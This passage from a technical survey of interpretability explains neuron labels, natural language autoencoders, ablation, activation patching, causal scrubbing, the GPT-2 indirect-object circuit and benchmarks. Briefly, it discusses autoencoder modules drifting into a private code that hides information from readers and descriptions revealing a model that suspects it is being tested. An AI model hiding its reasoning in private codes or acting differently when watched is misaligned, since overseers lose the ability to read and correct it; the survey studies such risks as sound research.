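- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
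- **Input synthesis.** From the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are good results, and simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it requires predicting the right strength at each token. Detection against random text is much easier. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron would fire strongly on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. Input synthesis shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but other things might activate it too.

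An appendix to the paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If, say, one in 200 of its strong activations came from tornadoes, a random sample of 20 would include no tornado cases about 90% of the time. The label "Colorado" would then pass the test but fail later on a tornado input, much as "the network uses a" did for the two-route network. Tigges and colleagues look for such modes by tracing which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one mode or one dominant mode, but some were polysemantic.

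The other gap is weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues describe less precisely than strong ones. They argue that strong activations matter most to the model's predictions. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, its loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. That justifies concentrating on strong activations to explain typical behaviour. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the 2.9% average rise could be concentrated in a few unusual passages.

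#### Labelling what a neuron writes

All the labels so far describe what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. The neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible if we look only at the texts that activate it, but it promotes the same word in both cases. The existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

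Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), explains that a neuron contributes by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. The list is part of the weights, so it cannot change between datasets as the apparent meanings of BERT's neurons did, but people still have to interpret it.

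The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that writes "John" for two unrelated reasons passes this test, because it writes only one concept each time. The reasons matter as much as the output to someone checking whether a medical model uses the right evidence. A neuron might write "malignant" in response to a tumour on one scan and to the scanner's make on another, so a complete label has to cover both what triggers the neuron and what it writes.

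Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them partly by their automated descriptions. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions are evidently informative enough to be useful, but they omit something that a trained classifier detects.

#### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp objections, according to *Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-authored the stricter 2023 test with Huang, considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay misled the public about the state of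 the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

Potts's first point was fair in October, when the essay was presented as a working hypothesis and its figures came from preliminary audits. It applies less to the measurements that followed in November. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because naming what most neurons respond to is only a small part of understanding how a model works. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

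Another objection concerns the choice of text. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results were based on. Testingthewaters argues that explanations are valuable because they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and proposes repeating the tests on nonsense text, jailbreaks, strange tokens known to make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a reasonable demand after the experience with BERT. Even if a label holds on ordinary web text, a safety team most needs it to be accurate on jailbreaks.

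The largest quantitative check so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examines how many neurons matter but does not test the labels. It covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measures how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, though in one family it rose by a factor of only 1.4.

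Goodfire's original 92.2% figure left out a "shared expert", a part of the model that processes every token. In the study, when that part was included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, more than twice the 7.8% implied by the original figure. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, and plans a separate labelling study.

These counts matter because errors in labels add up. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the neurons in a different model are not understood. If the same share applied to the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model, about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained neurons would be involved in processing every token. Most of them might be harmless, but explaining a high share of neurons does not by itself fully explain even one word of output.

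### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of labelling features one at a time, researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

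- The **activation verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
- The **activation reconstructor** reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation.

If h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the smaller this distance. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

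This formula doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true, or even whether they are in English. The verbaliser is rewarded when the reconstructor can turn its words back into the right numbers, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. The descriptions therefore start out as Claude's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

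They also tested whether the descriptions hid information in a private code by paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions are therefore readable, but they can still be false.

A statement, true or false, earns a reward only if it helps the reconstructor. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. This false statement still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so it may bring the reconstruction closer to the original than naming no source would.

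To see how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable statements from the descriptions and compare them with the text. The verbalisers made false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the descriptions became more informative by other measures. Statements about the general theme were true more often than those giving names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

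These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The descriptions are most interesting when they go beyond the text, for example when they indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, but the error rate for such claims is unknown. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is much simpler and less able to make things up. Auditors therefore treat the verbaliser's descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means.

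One test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt said it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the set-up was fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers without the edit. In a similar experiment that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked only about half the time.

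## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A network can represent a property accurately and never act on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden values. Their network takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe could read x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃. But h₁ has an outgoing weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output, and the network uses only h₃. Changing each value and watching the output reveals this difference, which the probe cannot detect.

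### Ablation

When researchers ablate a component, they replace its activation with another value. The simplest choice is zero, which assumes that zero means "no information". That is reasonable for a neuron or feature that is usually inactive, but less so for a component whose activation always lies between 9 and 11, since later components may depend on a value of about 10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* and suspected this was why.

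Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so it suits cases where researchers can build a set that varies only the information in question. It assumes that later components can handle the average. If a feature is always either 0 or 10, an average of 5 may be a value they have never received.

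Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is always a value the network actually produces, but it carries no information about the current input. This is usually the best ablation for testing whether a component's information matters. Results vary with the input drawn, so researchers have to average over many draws.

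### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. Suppose they run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace one component's activation with its value from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark or its location. The two prompts should differ only in the property being tested, because any other difference could also explain the change.

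*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that patching can go in either direction. Researchers can run the altered prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the original prompt, or run the original prompt and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt. The second option is stricter because information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the first, that information can also leave the circuit and pass through other components.

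Wang and colleagues introduced a finer version called path patching, which changes what one component sends along chosen paths and holds the other attention heads at their original values. It is the right choice for testing whether a component affects the output directly or through other heads.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention goes further than patching by testing a specific hypothesis about what a component computes. Researchers write their explanation as a small program, match one of its variables to part of the network, and replace the values of both with those from another input. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with the sum 17 + 25. The program adds the ones digits, carries a 1 and gets 42. If researchers replace that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the program outputs 32.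 They then patch the matching part of the network from the second prompt into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should also output 32.

The score is the share of input pairs on which the two agree:

interchange accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [ P(b, with X from s) = M(b, with F from s) ]

Here P is the program, M is the network, X is the variable and F is the part of the network that supposedly stores it. Each of the N pairs has a base input b and a source input s, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the accuracy is 100%, the program is a causal abstraction of the network for those swaps, which means it is a simpler description that remains correct when someone intervenes.

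The pairs have to be ones for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question, and one component stores either the position of the right answer or its letter. In the base question, the options are labeled A to D and the second is right. In the source question, the third is right. If the source options are also labeled A to D, both hypotheses predict that the patched model will answer "C". If they are labeled W to Z, the position hypothesis predicts "C" and the letter hypothesis predicts "Y".

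Interchange interventions are the natural choice for testing a claim about one variable, but they depend on someone choosing the right variable and the right place in the network to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong matches between variables and activations can miss structure that is there. Distributed alignment search automates part of this search by training a direction in the activations to maximise interchange accuracy.

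### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies which activations are interchangeable. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, component D reports whether either check succeeded, and component C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so swapping A's activation between them should not change the network's output. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input should not change the output either.

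The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks a random input that is equivalent under the explanation being tested and uses that input's activation, then does the same for the components that feed into it. One run can combine dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform as well as before.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is the result with shuffled labels, its explanations recovered 72% to 88%, and the most detailed one scored lowest. A simple account of induction, in which a model predicts that an earlier sequence will repeat, recovered only 35%. A revised account that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%.

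Causal scrubbing suits explanations that specify every important step. Even then, it cannot show which of two features the network uses if they always occur together in the data. It can also score an explanation too highly if the explanation omits components that push the network away from the right answer, because scrubbing may disable those components and so improve performance.

The scores are hard to interpret, too. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Co-author Buck Shlegeris later said the disappointing results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Others have reported good scores for explanations of toy networks, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

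### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues applied ablation and patching to a complete behaviour in a language model, and later researchers have tested the circuit they found more than almost any other. The task is to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the other name on 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates.

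Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John".

The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back to the input. They ended up with 26 heads. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

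| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
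| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers if someone ablates them |

They tested the roles separately. For example, they simulated the name movers attending to random names, and each head put the name among its five top predictions more than 95% of the time. An average head managed less than 20%. They also patched the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences to find out what these heads send. The logit difference was approximately

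2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the signal about John's position is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position. T is 1 if the signal about the name itself is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it names Mary. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally preferred "Mary". These heads mostly transmit where the repeated name is, and only secondarily which name it is.

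#### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran it with every other head mean-ablated. They took the averages from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated. Here M is the model, C is the circuit, F is the average logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K.

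**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. This is a decent result, but a circuit can be perfectly faithful or have a high sufficiency score even if the model contains a second copy that does the same job.

**Completeness** addresses this by requiring the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads:

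|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

If the model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy breaks the circuit while the model still works. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then searched for the worst cases by building K, the set of removed heads, one head at a time. At each step they picked a few heads at random and added the one that increased the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, so they did not make it obvious what the circuit was missing.

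**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some subset K of C that excludes v.

Every head passed if "large" means at least 1% of the original logit difference, but that is a low threshold and some only barely met it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later tested several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections made little difference in two of them.

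Wang and colleagues also built a deliberately naive circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have wrongly chosen the naive circuit. Removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

The 26 heads are also only part of the mechanism. The circuit tests did not ablate the MLP layers, which are the layers of neurons between attention layers. When the researchers ablated every MLP layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

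### Backup components

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, called backup heads, had taken over the copying. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest are more varied. The researchers suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the backup behavior, but they did not test this.

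Such compensation, often called self-repair, makes an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite later work by McGrath and others that found it in larger language models. Path patching partly solves this problem by freezing all the other heads while measuring one head's direct effect on the output, so backup heads cannot compensate. Researchers first identified the name movers this way.

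Self-repair is also easy to accept too quickly as an explanation. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) retested the task on 50 prompts and removed the six heads that had the strongest effects. This reduced the logit difference by only 22%, which Mahale attributed to backups, but removing six random heads reduced it by 29%. Backups may well be part of the explanation, but they don't explain why removing the chosen heads had a smaller effect than removing random ones.

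### The dispute over patching directions

Ablation can miss a component that the network uses. Patching a single direction can have the opposite problem and appear to find a feature where the network doesn't use one. The network from the start of this section shows how. For x = 1, its hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second input into the first along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

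0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The patch works perfectly because it moves half of the variation in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, into h₂, which is always 0 in normal use. This activates a dormant pathway and makes the direction seem to store x.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in real models. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name position in the MLP of layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They scored patches by the percentage of the logit difference they removed. A score above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

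| Where they patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Running state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the entire MLP activation helped the model slightly, but patching one direction inside it had a large effect, and most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The direction in the running state, which later layers read, behaved as a real feature should.

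Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information. They also argued that the test rules out good directions. In the small network, for example, h₃ itself has a disconnected part, and they calculated that removing it reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

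That calculation shortens the direction when it removes the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, and restoring that length makes the output 5 again. But the output is also 5 for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions. Their argument therefore depends on GPT-2, where earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP.

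Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything because their own studies routinely reach much higher accuracies. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a patch in one place that shifts almost half the logit difference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

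Successfully patching a direction shows that it can control the model's output. But if patching the whole component containing that direction does nothing, researchers need separate evidence that the model uses the direction in normal operation.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even without backups or dormant pathways, a score depends partly on how researchers do the ablation. With c = 0, the output of the two-route network is the a-neuron's value. Setting that neuron to 0 or resampling it gives the right output half the time. Setting it to its mean gives 0.5, which is never right. Mean ablation is therefore the most damaging of the three if we count correct answers, but the least damaging if we measure average squared error, which is 0.25 for mean ablation and 0.5 for the others.

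Miller and colleagues identified six choices in designing an ablation, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and which words in the prompt to include. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices, the scores of published circuits often changed significantly.

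They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. If the replacement activations come from sentences with random names, a circuit has to supply the names and work out which one is repeated. If they come from sentences with the same two names in swapped roles, the circuit only has to choose between them. A score can therefore be interpreted only with a full description of the ablation, and an explanation that holds under several ablations deserves more confidence.

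### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods under fixed conditions. It covers four tasks, including indirect objects and arithmetic, and four ordinary language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. One track evaluates methods that find circuits. For a circuit C that keeps a proportion k of the connections, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

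where m is the logit difference, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 over all circuit sizes:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A perfect score is 0. Mueller and colleagues also included a model they trained to implement a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5.

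| Method | Distance on GPT-2 Small, indirect objects (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, activations from altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
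| The same, with integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Attribution patching uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by taking several steps. Another method trains a mask to remove as many connections as possible without changing the model's behaviour.

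Most methods clearly beat chance at recovering the known circuit, but none came close to perfect. The distance score was a poor guide to which methods would succeed. Patching every connection had the best distance on GPT-2 but the worst recovery, possibly because the researchers had to run it on fewer examples. Mean ablation scored badly on GPT-2, where the test used altered prompts, but came second at recovering the known circuit. The two columns don't contradict each other, because they cover different models, but a good distance score is weak evidence that a method has found the true mechanism.

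The formula also gives small circuits very little weight. If every circuit with less than 2% of the connections failed completely (f = 0), that would add only 0.02 to the distance. The benchmark is also coarse because, as Arora and colleagues point out, its circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, which are much larger than individual features.

The second track tests whether methods can locate a variable, using interchange accuracy on inputs the model answers correctly. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 at the best layer.

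| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 93% | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Carried 1 in addition | 66% | 64% | 60% | 46% |
| Country of a city | 61% | 61% | 55% | 53% |

Here "neurons" means single entries in a list of activations. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than these overall, even though they are meant to isolate what a model represents. An interchange score tests the method and the hypothesis together, so the low scores for the carried 1 have two possible causes. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or Llama may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to.

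*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest progress on circuits in a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. On GPT-2, the best new methods reached a distance of 0.02, which is better than attribution patching but only equals the earlier score for patching every connection. The second team's method did much worse than the older ones on multiple-choice questions in Llama. The paper gives no scores for the new methods on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether these methods are better at finding true mechanisms.

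Gains were larger for locating variables. New versions of distributed alignment search raised the best accuracy for locating a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%. Only one new version was tested on the carried 1 in addition problems, and accuracy there stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method may itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the model.

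### The tests on the two-route network

The two-route network outputs a through the a-neuron when c = 0 and b through the b-neuron when c = 1. The table shows the test results for the claim "the network uses a" when all the test inputs, including those that supply replacement activations, have the same value of c.

| Test | When c = 0 | When c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the a-neuron to 0 | Output is wrong whenever a = 1 | Output never changes |
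| Set the b-neuron to 0 | Output never changes | Output is wrong whenever b = 1 |
| Patch the a-neuron from an input with the other value of a | Output always flips | Output never changes |
| Interchange accuracy of the program "output a" | 100% | 50% |
| Outputs preserved by causal scrubbing | 100% | 50% |

On the common inputs, every test gives the best possible result. As a one-neuron circuit, the a-neuron also passes all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria, including completeness, which is meant to detect a second route. When c = 0, the b-neuron is inactive, so removing the a-neuron from both the circuit and the network leaves neither with any information about a. The b-route does not take over after damage as a backup would, so no ablation on these inputs can reveal it.

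Including the rare inputs barely helps if they appear at their natural rate. With c = 1 on one input in 10,000, causal scrubbing changes the output in three situations: when the original input has c = 1 and a differs from b, when the a-neuron's replacement value comes from an input where c = 1 silenced it, and when the b-neuron's replacement value comes from an input that activated it. Each happens about once in 20,000 runs, so scrubbing preserves about 99.985% of the outputs. For comparison, Redwood Research's best explanation of its bracket checker recovered 88%.

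## Ruling out other explanations that pass the same tests

On common inputs, two incompatible claims about the two-route network pass every test so far. One is that the network uses a, and the other is that it uses a unless c = 1, when it uses b. Researchers call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes all the tests.

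*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy X. The network outputs 1 if A or B is 1, so its output always equals X. The output might depend on A alone, on B alone or on both. If researchers keep A and set B to 0, the output still always equals X, and the same is true if they keep only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are symmetrical.

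Setting one component to the value it has on the other input distinguishes between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts when X = 0.

| Explanation | Output if A is set to 1 | Output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

Testing more inputs could not have settled this, because X has only two values. The researchers needed a different kind of test, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which kind will work. In the two-route network, setting the b-neuron to 1 by hand on a common input would raise the output by 1. This would reveal the neuron's connection to the output, but not whether any real input activates the neuron.

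### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common the problem is by training networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign every neuron in each circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

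They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The same algorithm could match different sets of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out more generally that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

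One circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how a single neuron can have so many interpretations. Its first layer has two neurons, one for "the inputs are not both 1" and one for "neither input is 1". A neuron in the next layer takes both as input. Its activation is continuous, so interpreting the neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off between "off" and "on". With a cut-off of 0.78, it could be interpreted as "the first neuron or the second is on" or as "the first neuron is on". These differ only when the second neuron is on and the first is off, which can't happen because both inputs would have to be 0 and 1 at once. With a cut-off of 0.99, the same neuron computes the XOR of the two inputs.

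The totals overstate how many distinct explanations there are. In that second network, four of 56 candidate formulas matched perfectly. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons with "on" and "off" swapped. But other interpretations differ in substance, such as on which layer first computes the answer.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to perform many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in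 its last few layers alone.

### Comparing outputs on more inputs

One way to choose between circuits is to compare their outputs on more inputs. In 2026, researchers tried this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several circuits agreed with the full network on all four combinations of 0 and 1. The researchers also tested these inputs with random noise added, and inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1).

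The two best circuits remained nearly tied. Near the input (0, 0), one seemed to follow the network's raw output less closely than the other, but it matched the network's final 0-or-1 answers more often. Outside the training range, the researchers could not tell the two circuits apart.

They had trained that network on noisy inputs. When they trained another with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but different tests ranked them differently. One circuit did better than its rival under noise but worse outside the training range. Some circuits even gave more correct answers under noise than the full network did, which counts against them as explanations of that network.

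The difference comes from training. A network trained on noisy inputs learns where the boundary between the answers 0 and 1 should lie, so circuits taken from it tend to extrapolate in similar ways. A network trained on only four exact points can put the boundary almost anywhere between and beyond them, and its circuits gave very different outputs there. Ranking such circuits by their outputs is therefore valid only for the inputs used to produce the ranking.

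### Transcoders that use a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly but compute it in a different way. In the note on mechanistic faithfulness, Olah built an example in which the layer's true mechanism is known. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these features, two for each number in the list. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

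p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ and b are numbers set by training. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature is active on p and produces p, but is inactive on an input such as (1, 0, 0, …). The feature has memorised p, although the layer treats p like any other input.

The transcoder does this because its training rewards sparsity. Without the extra feature, it needs three active features to reconstruct p, one for each 1. The extra feature can reconstruct p by itself, and the three ordinary features shift slightly so that they stay off when the input is p. Memorisation therefore requires both a repeated input and a reward for sparsity. Olah found that the product of the two determined whether such a feature appeared.

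The reconstruction of p is accurate, so checking the output at p does not reveal the error. But an attribution graph for p would wrongly show that the first output depends on all three inputs. A small change to an input can expose this. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the first three outputs of the real layer become (0.9, 1, 1), while the memorising feature with λ = 1 and b = 2 gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

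The Jacobian records all such sensitivities at once. It is a grid of numbers that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two grids are:

| | Real layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
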